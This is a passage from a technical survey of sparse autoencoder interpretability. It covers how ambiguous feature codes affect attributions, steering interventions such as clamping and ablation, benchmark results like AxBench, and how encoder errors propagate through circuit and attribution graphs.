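At x = (1, 1) the output is 0.5. The gradient there is still (1, 0.5), so activation times gradient gives the same attributions as before. Their sum is 1.5 under every code, which no longer equals the output.

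The zero-sum rule fails for ablations of single features because their effects don't have a fixed total. With the code (1, 1, 0), removing either feature brings the output down to zero, so each has an effect of 0.5 and the effects sum to 1. With the code (0, 0, 1), only feature 3 is on, so the total is just its effect of 0.5.

Integrated gradients restores the rule by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the actual input. Here the baseline is a code of all zeros, and every activation increases in proportion until the code reaches z. Because D is linear, the activation vector moves in a straight line from 0 to x for every code that fits x exactly. The average gradient along this line, ḡ, is therefore the same for all of these codes, and the attributions z_j(d_j·ḡ) always sum to F(x) − F(0).

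In the example, the path is above the threshold only in its last third, so ḡ = (⅓, ⅙). One code gives contributions of ⅓ and ⅙ for features 1 and 2, and the other gives ½ for feature 3. The contributions now add up to the output, but how to divide it among the features is as ambiguous as before.

Nonlinearity also makes the output's sensitivity to a feature vary with the input. Near x = (0, 0), a small amount of any feature has no effect on this output, while near (1, 1), one unit of feature 3 adds 1.5. A feature's average attribution over a corpus then depends on its average activation, the average sensitivity to it, and whether it tends to be strong where the model is sensitive to it. Guo and colleagues' comparison of regression and ablation includes a covariance term for this reason. Recovering a feature's average activation is no longer enough to find its average attribution.

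### Where reconstruction error enters

Trained dictionaries leave an error e = x − Dz, which also affects the output. For a linear readout,

g·x = z₁(g·d₁) + z₂(g·d₂) + … + g·e.

If two codes leave errors e and e′, the changes in the feature attributions sum to g·(e − e′) instead of zero, because only the total that includes the error's contribution is fixed. At (1, 1), for example, the code (0, 0, 0.9) gives feature 3 an attribution of 1.35 and leaves 0.15 to the error.

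An error that is small compared with x can still strongly affect the output. Shi and colleagues warn that intervening on a component with little variance can have a large effect. If the active features fit x by least squares, e is perpendicular to all their directions. In an extreme case, an output that depends only on the component of x along e would come entirely from the error, and every active feature would have an attribution of zero.

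Guo and colleagues leave the error in place when they intervene on a feature at one layer. But in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) found that such an intervention can change the error at a later layer of Pythia-70M. Li ablated features at layer 3 and predicted the SAE's new code at layer 4 in two ways. The usual method, which assumes that the same features stay active, had a median relative prediction error of 0.739. A method that also predicts which features turn on or off reduced this to 0.121.

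Li then put each predicted code back into the model, keeping the old reconstruction error, to predict how the ablation changed the model's preference for the correct verb form. The more accurate codes gave worse predictions, with an average error of 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the usual method and 0.237 for predicting no change. Features turning on and off had changed the reconstruction by more than the activation vector changed, and in the real model a change in the reconstruction error cancelled the excess. Attributions that hold this error fixed can therefore include feature effects that don't occur in the model.

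### How stable attributions are in practice

No published study seems to have measured how attributions vary between alternative codes for one fixed dictionary. A direct test would use several methods to infer codes for the same tokens, then multiply each code by the same sensitivities. Existing studies provide indirect evidence.

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that matching directions don't guarantee matching effects. They compare two features by what removing each does to the output across many tokens. If the output is linear in x, the similarity of these effects is the product of two numbers. One is the cosine between the directions' effects on the output, and the other is the features' co-activation, which is

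average(z_j z_k) / √(average(z_j²) × average(z_k²)).

With a single output, the cosine is 1 or −1, so only co-activation can weaken the match. Suppose two encoders for the three-feature dictionary are both correct except at (1, 1), where one always returns feature 3 and the other always returns features 1 and 2. Their directions are identical, but the similarity of their effects is only 0.43 for feature 3 and 0.85 for features 1 and 2. Suvorikova and colleagues also compare trained SAEs across four language models, but their method for confidence intervals covers directions and activations, not effects on the output.

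Li comes closest to separating sensitivities from codes in a trained model. Li used SAEs with 16,384 features, trained from six random starting points on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M, and calculated, for each token, how sensitive every encoder score at the second layer was to every feature at the first. Researchers use these sensitivities as edges in a graph of the model's computation. Li then tried to reconstruct one run's sensitivities from another's by writing each direction as a sparse combination of the other run's directions.

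For the features active in the first run, this reconstruction captured 85% of the squared size of the sensitivities. When Li kept only the features that were also active in the second run's own codes, the figure fell to 47%. Most of the loss came from features that had just missed the cutoff for being active. Restoring the 10% of inactive features nearest the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, compared with 11% for a random 10%.

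This is good evidence that sensitivities carry over between runs better than the selection of active features. But the two runs also had different dictionaries. Only 20% of the decoder columns matched a single column from the other run, so the loss can't be attributed to the ambiguity of the code alone.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tests how removing features affects GPT-2's predictions. The experiment removed random sets of features from the SAE's reconstruction and passed the result to later layers. It removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active less often, but removing the stable features still harmed next-token prediction much more. Stable features, whose directions recur between runs, therefore account for most of the effect on prediction, at least on average, though their attributions on a particular token could still be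 wrong.

Doing well on an ablation test doesn't establish stability either. In one standard test, researchers zero features and check whether this affects the intended classifier but not others. On Pythia-160M, Nelson and colleagues found that iSAE-ME, whose active features agreed least between runs, scored highest (0.044), while AbsTopK, whose active features agreed most, scored lowest (0.031).

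*PhysSAE* (2026) reports that, in networks trained to solve differential equations, directions matched poorly between SAE runs, with an average cosine of about 0.35, but a measure of how concentrated causal effects are was stable between separately trained networks. These results don't test the same thing, because the second doesn't compare SAEs trained on the same network.

Some variation would remain even if every code were known. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found that the exact causal effect of a network component varies widely from one input to another. Methods that combine these effects into a circuit amplified the variation.

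### Grouping features

One remedy is to add up the attributions of features that can replace one another. In the example, these are all three features, and their attributions total 1.5, which an analyst could have calculated from x without a dictionary.

A group's total attribution is more informative when some features lie outside the group. Suppose x had a third entry, and a fourth feature had the direction (0, 0, 1). Changing that feature's activation could not offset any change the first three features make to x, so the first three's total attribution and feature 4's attribution would both be fixed. In general, a group's total attribution is fixed for every linear readout if no nonzero vector is a linear combination of both the group's columns and the columns outside it.

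However, a group may have no single meaning. The best label for the group in the example is "French, legal or recipe", which wouldn't explain why the model produced its output. Large dictionaries make this worse. With 4,096 random columns in 768 dimensions, the only group that meets the condition is the whole dictionary. Limiting the number of active features can make smaller groups possible, because it rules out many of the exchanges.

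The unstable features in GPT-2 are hard to treat as a group, even though they lie in similar subspaces across runs. The effective dimension of that subspace is 59–65% of the full space, or roughly 450 to 500 dimensions, which is far too many for one label. The stable features have an effective dimension of about 80%, so the two subspaces must overlap, and some of the contribution to an output can still be attributed to either group.

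A group of features can be useful for changing a model's behaviour even if it has no clear meaning. *CircuitSteer* (2026) selects connected features in Gemma-2-2B and averages their directions. Repeating the selection with different example prompts gave an overlap between the selected connections of only 0.58 on one task and 0.77 on another, but the averaged directions still had cosines of 0.90–0.97. Every run used the same SAE, so this doesn't show that the average would stay similar if the SAE were retrained.

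### Reporting ranges or sensitivities

An analyst can instead report every attribution consistent with the permitted codes. At (1, 1), feature 3's attribution is either 0 or 1.5 if activations are on-or-off, and can be anything from 0 to 1.5 if they are graded. The ranges for features 1 and 2 are 0 to 1 and 0 to 0.5. The three attributions can't vary independently, because they must add up to 1.5 and their upper limits add up to 3.

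A range depends on the analyst's assumptions as well as on the network. Allowing only one active feature shrinks feature 3's range to the single value 1.5, which is wrong for every French legal text. Adding the opposite column d₄ without a sparsity limit makes feature 1's range infinite. If the analyst can justify a probability distribution over codes, it gives a narrower answer. With the exponential activations used earlier, feature 3's expected attribution is 0.87, and the middle 90% of the probability runs from 0.12 to 1.45, which is still almost as wide as the original range. Calculating ranges for thousands of features also takes much more work than running an encoder once.

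Sensitivities avoid the problem, because calculating them requires only the direction and the gradient at x. But a sensitivity describes how adding a feature would change the output, not how much the feature contributed to it. In the linear example, the recipe feature has a sensitivity of 1.5 on every token, even in text that contains no recipe. Any error in the direction also carries over to the sensitivity. If training has tilted the Paris direction towards the France direction, the sensitivity for "Paris" will include part of the effect of "France".

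Comparing sensitivities also requires a choice of scale, which the data don't determine. Doubling the length of d₃ halves z₃, so the attribution stays the same but the sensitivity doubles. If all columns have length one, the recipe feature's sensitivity is 1.06 instead of 1.5, barely more than the French feature's 1. Multiplying each sensitivity by the feature's typical strength when it is on would remove this dependence on scale, but would require a reliable estimate of that strength.

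## Which kinds of steering depend on the inferred activation?

Researchers often steer a model by altering x while it runs, for example to make it write about a topic or refuse a request. Some ways of steering with an SAE never use the encoder, while others depend on it completely.

### Adding, clamping and ablating

Adding a direction replaces x with x + c d_j, where the researcher chooses the strength c. The formula contains no feature activation.

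Clamping sets feature j's activation to a target c, which replaces x with x + (c − z_j)d_j. Ablation, which researchers also use to test circuits, is clamping with c = 0, which gives x − z_j d_j. Both need the encoder's value for z_j.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first published in 2024, describes clamping as a longer procedure. It splits x into the SAE's reconstruction and an error, changes one entry of the code, decodes the new code and adds the old error back. The other features' activations cancel out:

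D(z with z_j set to c) + (x − Dz) = x + (c − z_j)d_j.

So an encoder can be wrong about every other feature without affecting the result.

In the three-feature example, take x = (1, 1), feature 3 and c = 5. The last two rows of the table show two further interventions.

| Intervention | New activation vector | If the code is (0, 0, 1) | If the code is (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | x + 5d₃ | (6, 6) | (6, 6) |
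| Clamping | x + (5 − z₃)d₃ | (5, 5) | (6, 6) |
| Ablation | x − z₃d₃ | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Multiplying the activation by 5 | x + 4z₃d₃ | (5, 5) | (1, 1) |
| Adding only if the feature is on | x + 5d₃ if z₃ > 0 | (6, 6) | (1, 1) |

An actual encoder returns the same code for x = (1, 1) whatever the text. If it returns feature 3, ablating "recipes" turns a French legal text's activation vector into (0, 0). The researcher meant to remove only "recipes", which was absent, but removed everything the vector contained.

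### Large and small targets

If two codes disagree about z_j by one unit, clamping z_j to a target c gives two activation vectors that differ by d_j, whatever c is. That difference matters less when the intervention is large. If the codes infer values of 0 and 1, clamping to c = 100 changes the activation by 100 or 99 units along d_j. Clamping to c = 1 changes it by one unit or not at all, so clamping then depends on the code as much as ablation does.

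A target between the two possible activations is worse, because the sign of the change then depends on the inferred code. With c = 0.5, clamping moves x down to (0.5, 0.5) under one code and up to (1.5, 1.5) under the other. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) adds directions instead of clamping to avoid such sign flips.

Averages over the corpus show the same contrast. Suppose again that the encoder is wrong only at (1, 1), where it always returns feature 3. Clamping feature 3 to 5 on every token then adds an average of 4.92 units, compared with 4.96 if the codes were correct. Ablating it removes 0.078 units, almost twice the correct 0.04.

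Researchers often clamp to high values. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that interesting results typically required values outside the range observed in the training data. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes clamping a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its maximum, which changed the model's answer to a question about getting to the grocery store. Clamping at that strength adds between four and five times the maximum, so an error in z_j can change that amount by at most a quarter.

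*Scaling Monosemanticity* found that with a target around 100 times the maximum, the model usually produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. Even moderate strengths can produce effects that never occur in ordinary text. Suppose the output in the example is max(0, x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 4). No combination of the three features reaches the threshold, so feature 3 never affects the output in ordinary use. But adding 5d₃ at (1, 1) raises the output from 0 to 5.

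### Steering only when a feature fires

A researcher might steer only on tokens where a feature is active, to avoid steering the rest of the text. The strength c is then fixed, but the encoder's output determines where it is applied. Raising c no longer makes the encoder's errors less important, because each false detection applies the full strength to the wrong token.

With the same encoder, 49% of the interventions meant for recipes would be applied to French legal texts. Multiplying an activation has the same weakness, because a feature that the encoder wrongly leaves at zero stays at zero whatever the multiplier.

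### Detection and steering on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering separately. It used 500 concepts, taken from published labels of SAE features, for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. For detection, it measured how well the encoder's output separated texts with a concept from texts without it. For steering, it added the feature's decoder column while the model answered 10 instructions per concept. A judge model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so an answer rated zero on any of them scores zero overall.

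They also tried a second way of choosing features, called SAE-A, which picks whichever feature best detects the concept in labelled training texts.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE-A, feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |

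Choosing better detectors greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. A feature's encoder weights can therefore detect a concept well even if its decoder column is poor at producing it. Difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation vector of texts without the concept from that of texts with it, beat both SAE methods at both detection and steering.

Adding still depends partly on the encoder in this benchmark, because Wu and colleagues set the strength to a multiple of the feature's maximum recorded activation. Each feature has one such maximum, which doesn't change from token to token. They tried 14 multiples and kept the best. Computing the maximum on a different set of texts lowered the average score only from 0.165 to 0.152.

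Clamping scored much worse than adding, averaging 0.088. A version of clamping that only raised activations that were below the target scored 0.090. The two scores should be similar, since few activations exceed a high target.

The reason clamping did so badly is less clear. The printed formula for clamping computes z_j as the encoder's weights times x, without the offset or the threshold that normally turns a feature off. If the experiments followed this formula, clamping subtracted some of the direction even on tokens where the feature was off. That might also explain why very small targets affected the text much as very large ones did. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that clamping is generally worse.

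### Choosing directions by their effects

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that the benchmark used the wrong features. As in VocabProj, they start by listing the tokens that each decoder column promotes most, in this case the top 20. They then give each feature two scores:

- The **input score** is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list.
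- The **output score** measures how likely and how highly ranked the best-placed token on the list becomes when they strongly amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

In a sample of 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while features in the last third showed the reverse. Few features scored high on both.

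One early feature, with an input score of 0.82, activated on "primary". Steering with it did little at moderate strengths and produced "school school school" at high ones. A later feature with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 made the model write fluently about hair.

The scores show that the texts where a feature activates can be a poor guide to what its direction does, but a low input score doesn't mean the encoder is wrong. A feature that activates on "she brushed her" and promotes "hair" would score zero while working correctly.

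Arad and colleagues found that keeping only features with output scores above 0.9 raised the average number of listed tokens per text in open-ended generation from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference.

On AxBench, they report a two- to threefold improvement over the published SAE scores, but their own scores were already higher before they selected any features. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised their AxBench score by a factor of about 1.9 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B (from 0.293 to 0.546) and about 1.2 at layer 31 (from 0.387 to 0.470). They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge might explain the higher starting point. The filtered averages also leave out the concepts whose features failed the test, while the averages for competing methods include every concept.

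Their intervention depends on the encoder more than simple addition does. They add a multiple of the largest activation that any feature has on the prompt, then replace x with the decoded result, which discards the reconstruction error. At (1, 1), the codes (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) both have a largest activation of 1, so they give the same added amount, while the code (½, ½, ½) would give half as much.

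Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also found that the benchmark had underestimated SAEs, but they relied mainly on the encoder to choose features. They ran Gemma-2-9B on Stack Exchange posts, measured how often each feature fired in each post, and matched features to the tags users had given the posts. They kept the 50 best matches among features that passed a low threshold on Arad and colleagues' output score. They then clamped each feature to one of 20 high values.

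On several forums, Jørgensen and Hansen's features steered about as well as LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights, although prompting still did better. Removing the output-score test lowered performance only modestly, so features chosen by when they fired did steer well. This seems to conflict with the SAE-A result. The results may differ because Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for every concept on a fixed list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the concepts for which they had found a good feature. Prompting also scored higher on Jørgensen and Hansen's concepts than on Wu and colleagues', which suggests that their concepts were easier.

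Two other studies support relying less on activation statistics. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds, across several tasks and steering methods, that the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour aren't the best set for steering. Features whose directions resemble that of a probe trained on the behaviour tend to steer comparably well, even when activation statistics would not select some of them. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) finds that how closely other decoder columns surround a feature's column partly predicts how steerable the feature is, with an AUROC of 0.822 in the best case. Correlations between a feature's activations and those of other features don't improve the prediction once the analysis accounts for how sparse the feature's activations are. The geometric measures work less well in late layers, and on Qwen3-8B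 they predict whether a feature responds to steering but not how strongly.

### Reading a steering vector with an encoder

Many steering vectors are made without an SAE. A common method takes pairs of prompts, one showing a behaviour and one not, and averages the differences between their activation vectors. Running an SAE's encoder on the result seems a natural way to find out which features the vector contains.

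*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) shows why this fails. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi built a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, from 340 pairs of prompts for Gemma 2 2B. The encoder's two strongest features for this vector were feature 4888, at 95.0, and feature 15603, at 36.3. When they encoded a vector of zeros, which contains no features, the same two features had nearly the same activations, 89.1 and 35.9.

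The numbers came mostly from the encoder's offsets. Ordinary activation vectors share a large constant component, and the encoder learns offsets to cancel it. For feature 4888, the component is strongly negative and the offset is about +86. Subtracting one activation vector from another to make a steering vector removes the component, but the encoder still adds the offset. Making the steering vector longer doesn't restore the component.

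A second problem, which would remain even with the right offsets, is that the encoder can't return negative numbers. If the two prompts have codes z⁺ and z⁻, the difference between their model activations is D(z⁺ − z⁻), apart from reconstruction error, and some entries of z⁺ − z⁻ will be negative. Of the features active on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51.2% were stronger on the prompts without the behaviour, and the encoder sets these features to zero.

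The encoder can also assign the effect to a different feature. Feature 14004 fired strongly on the prompts without corrigible answers, so the steering vector pointed away from its direction. Feature 3517 rarely fired on either kind of prompt, but its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.82 with feature 14004's. The encoder therefore returned zero for feature 14004 and a positive activation for feature 3517. An analyst would conclude that the vector adds feature 3517, when it mainly removes feature 14004.

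At about the same time, other researchers kept the dictionary but found the coefficients by optimisation. Mayne and colleagues note that this avoids the offset problem but still needs a way to handle negative coefficients. An AbsTopK encoder can return negative activations, but encoding a difference would still leave out the constant component.

Mayne and colleagues suggested encoding the two prompts separately and subtracting the codes, which would address both problems. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) similarly chooses features by comparing SAE activations on positive and negative examples, then adds the chosen feature's direction to x. But subtracting codes doesn't remove the ambiguity in each code. If the two prompts have activation vectors (1, 1) and (0, 0), the steering vector is (1, 1), and the analyst still can't tell whether it contains feature 3 or features 1 and 2.

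### Side effects

Steering can have its intended effect and still change much else. In Wu and colleagues' tests, increasing the steering strength always made the model follow instructions less well. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider this a reason to prefer prompting in products.

Duan measured the side effects of steering with 300 features in each of four models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-8B, by adding one unit of each feature's direction at the last token. One measure is how consistently steering changes the next-token scores across contexts. The other is the number of features in a later layer's SAE that change noticeably, relative to the size of the change in the scores.

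Statistics that Duan computed before steering predicted both consistency and spread to other features better than a feature's frequency or typical strength did, though only weakly for Gemma-2-2B. Choosing features by these predictions reduced both kinds of side effect in GPT-2. In Pythia, it reliably improved only consistency, and in Llama, it reliably reduced only the spread to other features.

Counting changed features depends on the later SAE's encoder, even if steering didn't use an encoder. Suppose the later SAE had the three-feature dictionary, and steering changed its input from (1, 1) to (6, 6). If its encoder returned (0, 0, 1) before and (0, 0, 6) after, one feature changed. If it returned (6, 6, 0) after, all three did. The activation vectors are the same in both cases, so part of the measured spread could come from the encoder switching between codes. Measuring changes in the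 next-token scores avoids this problem because it doesn't use the encoder.

### What a successful steer vindicates

Many researchers take steering as evidence that SAE features are real. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* quotes one team that turned features up and down "to verify our feature interpretations".

Steering by addition tests the SAE's decoder direction d_j. Once someone has chosen the feature and the strength c, replacing the encoder with a random number generator would leave x + c d_j unchanged. The steer would succeed just as often, so its success can't show that the encoder infers the correct activation on any token. The same is nearly true of clamping to a high target.

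Successful steering can support a claim about the decoder column if the researcher rules out simpler explanations. For example, adding a large vector in any direction may change what a model writes. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares feature directions on a Qwen model with up to 50 random directions at the same strength. That strength is 1,000, and the activation vectors of generated tokens have an average length of about 840. In He and colleagues' experiments on refusal, steering with randomly chosen features disrupted the model indiscriminately, while the selected feature gave the highest refusal rates on unsafe prompts. This is good evidence that the selected feature's direction matters for refusal.

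Jørgensen and Hansen make a stronger argument, that successful steering confirms a feature's label. Their labels came from the encoder, so a random encoder would have produced random labels, and steering towards those labels would have failed. Their success therefore shows that the encoder's firing was associated with the right topic across many posts.

But that association can be strong even if the encoder misses the topic most of the time. With the settings they chose, their matching score weights the false-alarm rate 999 times as heavily as the miss rate. A feature that fires in 20% of baseball posts and in no others would score 0.33, while one that fires in every baseball post and in 1% of the rest would score only 0.17. The first feature would get the label "baseball", and its direction might steer the model towards baseball very well, even though the feature stays off in four out of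 five baseball posts.

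## How do errors in feature activations spread through a circuit?

A circuit is a graph of the steps by which a model computes an output. Its nodes are usually features on particular tokens, and its edges show how strongly one feature affects another. Attribution at a single layer divides an output among the features of one activation vector. A circuit chains these divisions across many layers, so one wrong activation can change the apparent role of distant nodes.

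### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits for Pythia-70M out of SAE features. In one task, the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers" call for different verbs, and the output m is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The method has five steps:

1. At every layer, run SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. This writes each vector as x = Dz + e, where e is the reconstruction error. Every feature and every error is a candidate node.
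2. Record each feature's activation on the first prompt, z_j, and on the second, z_j′.
3. Score each feature by (z_j′ − z_j)(d_j·∇m). This estimates how much m would change if the feature took its value from the other prompt. To improve the estimate, Marks and colleagues average the gradient over ten points between the two values.
4. Average the scores over many pairs of prompts, and keep the nodes whose scores exceed a threshold in absolute value.
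5. Score each edge by multiplying the change in the earlier node, its effect on the later node, and the later node's effect on m. Drop the edges below a second threshold.

If there is no natural second prompt, z_j′ is zero.

An encoder error cancels in step 3 if it is the same on both prompts. But suppose the two activation vectors are very close to (1, 1), on either side of a point where the encoder switches from the code (1, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1). Features 1, 2 and 3 then score −1, −0.5 and +1.5 with the earlier readout g = (1, 0.5). All three could pass the threshold even though x has hardly changed.

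### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder instead of SAEs. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. They trained such transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a companion paper applies the method to nine behaviours of Haiku. To explain one output on one prompt, they proceed as follows:

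1. Run the model and record which transcoder features are active on each token.
2. Replace each MLP output with the transcoder's prediction plus an error vector that makes up the difference. Freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at their values on this prompt.
3. Calculate the edge from feature s to a later feature t as z_s·w_st. The weight w_st is the effect of one unit of s on t's encoder score, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.
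4. Take the absolute values of the edges and rescale them so that the edges into each node sum to 1. A node's influence is the total over all paths from it to the output, where each path counts as the product of its edges.
5. Keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.
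6. Label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand into "supernodes".

The error vectors ensure that the model built in step 2 has the same output as the original on this prompt, but the two may respond differently to a change.

Others have since adopted this procedure. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* calculates the edges for any model with trained transcoders. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same approach but calculates incoming edges only for the 7,500 most influential features. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) also explains the attention patterns, which the original method takes as given.

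Both methods use the encoder's output at every stage.

| Stage | Sparse feature circuits | Attribution graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of nodes | Features whose activations differ between the prompts | Features with nonzero activations on the prompt |
| Edge weights | Change in the earlier feature's activation, times two gradients | Earlier feature's activation, times a weight |
| Pruning | Each node's own score | Influence along all paths to the output |
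| Labels | Texts with the highest activations, and tokens most affected by ablation | Texts with high activations, promoted tokens, and connected features |

The methods differ most in pruning. Marks and colleagues calculate ∇m as if the SAEs were not there, so an encoder error at one layer affects the edges but not the node scores at other layers. In an attribution graph, influence is a product of edges along a path, so a wrong activation also changes the influence of the nodes that lead to it.

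A feature's label can be wrong even when its activations are right. Ameisen and colleagues checked their addition features against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and found that they had mislabelled some of the features from text examples. For instance, they had thought one feature was active for any sum ending in 5, but it was active only when the two numbers being added ended in 6 and 9.

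### Weights that don't depend on the prompt

As in the transcoder circuits for single-cell models, the edge from feature s to a later feature t contains a virtual weight that is the same on all prompts. This weight is the dot product of t's encoder weights with the sum of the vectors that s writes between the two layers. On a particular prompt, the edge equals this weight times s's activation, z_s, plus whatever the attention heads carry from s to t.

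Every feature has some virtual weight to almost every later feature, so virtual weights alone don't make a circuit. Ameisen and colleagues sampled the connections of 1,000 features and checked them on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest one in a million positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. They call these weights interference.

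They filter it out by multiplying each virtual weight by average(z_s z_t) / average(z_t), which is the average activation of s, weighted by how strongly t is on. The resulting weights depend on the codes again, through averages over the corpus. Suppose a later feature is on only for French legal texts that aren't recipes, because it also takes input from neighbouring tokens. With correct codes, the French feature is always on when the later feature is, so its weight stays unchanged. With an encoder that always returns "recipe" at (1, 1), the French feature's weight to the later feature becomes zero, and the recipe feature keeps a weight it should have lost.

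### Four errors in a small graph

Suppose a French legal text has x = (1, 1), and an earlier layer has a "French spelling" feature that writes (1, 0) into x and a "legal term" feature that writes (0, 1). The output is again x₁ + 0.5x₂, or 1.5. In the correct graph, the French spelling feature activates feature 1, which adds 1 to the output, and the legal term feature activates feature 2, which adds 0.5. By Ameisen and colleagues' rule, the French spelling feature has two-thirds of the influence and the legal term feature has one-third.

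The next table shows how this changes with four kinds of error. In the second row, the encoder calculates feature 3 as max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and leaves the other two off.

| Error | Code | Influence of French spelling | Influence of legal term | Influence of error node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1, 0) | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| False node | (0, 0, 1) | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Missing node | (0, 1, 0) | 0% | 33% | 67% |
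| Wrong magnitude | (0.7, 1, 0) | 47% | 33% | 20% |
| Mass moved to the error node | (0.7, 0.7, 0) | 47% | 23% | 30% |

The false "recipe" node does the most damage to the explanation. The correct graph has two separate paths, but in this one French spelling and the legal term together activate "recipe", which then produces the whole output. The two earlier features have the right activations, but their influence is wrong because their path runs through the false node. A reader can't detect this from the graph, because the wrong code reconstructs x perfectly and the error node is empty.

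A missing node leaves a visible gap. Error nodes in attribution graphs have no incoming edges, so the path from French spelling stops and its influence falls to zero, which Ameisen and colleagues call "chain-breaking". In Marks and colleagues' circuits, error nodes do have incoming edges, so the path would continue through the error node, though nobody could say what that node means. Feature absorption leaves a less visible gap because another feature takes over the missing one's contribution, as the "short" feature did for "starts with S".

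If one activation is too small, its feature loses influence relative to the others and may fall below the pruning threshold. If all the activations shrink by the same proportion, the error node gains influence, but the ratio between French spelling and the legal term stays at two to one. The size of the error node therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether the rest of the graph is right.

### How errors accumulate

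If each node in a circuit is correct with probability 0.9 and errors are independent, a chain of five nodes is entirely correct with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. One of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs has 55 nodes left after standard pruning, and under the same assumptions the probability that all of them are correct would be 0.3%. Each node would need to be correct with probability 0.987 for there to be an even chance that all 55 were correct.

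But errors are unlikely to be independent, because errors within one code often occur together. At (1, 1), for example, a single wrong choice creates one false node and two missing ones. Without independence, the probability that all five nodes are correct could be anything from 50%, if no two errors ever occur together, to 90%, if they always do.

Errors at different places in the model may coincide too, because some tokens are hard for every SAE. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied reconstruction errors in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. Small and larger SAEs mostly reconstructed the same tokens badly. A linear function of x also predicted 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length. These results concern reconstruction, which can be perfect even when the feature activations are wrong, but they suggest that some prompts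 produce circuits with many errors and others produce circuits with few.

A feature enters the circuit because its estimated effect is large, and overestimating its activation makes that estimate larger. The nodes in a circuit may therefore be wrong more often than the encoder's active features in general.

Requiring every node to be correct is also a strict standard, because swapping two features in the same supernode hardly changes the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues find grouping features necessary in practice. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them. An analyst who needs a "say 'during'" node has to assemble it from different features on different prompts.

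### How much of the computation goes to error nodes

Researchers report two scores for the share of a graph that the features explain. Completeness is the fraction of the input to each node that comes from something other than an error, averaged over nodes in proportion to their influence. The replacement score is the fraction of the influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens without ending at an error. (*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) gives similar definitions for a graph in which only selected, grouped features count as explained.)

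The completeness and replacement scores diverge as paths get longer. Suppose every node in a chain of five links receives 80% of its input from the previous node and 20% from an error. Completeness is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8⁵, or 0.33.

Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for one example prompt. The cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A set of ordinary transcoders, one per layer, had nearly the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Path length probably explains most of the difference. On another example prompt, the average path was 2.3 links long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders. Raising each completeness to the power of the corresponding path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the replacement scores.

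These scores depend on dictionaries with substantial reconstruction error. In Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoders, the normalised error was 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports an explained variance of about 0.7–0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with a replacement score of 0.8 and a completeness of 0.95. Completeness can far exceed explained variance because it gives little weight to errors that barely affect the output. The prompts and models differ from Ameisen and colleagues', so the higher scores needn't mean better graphs.

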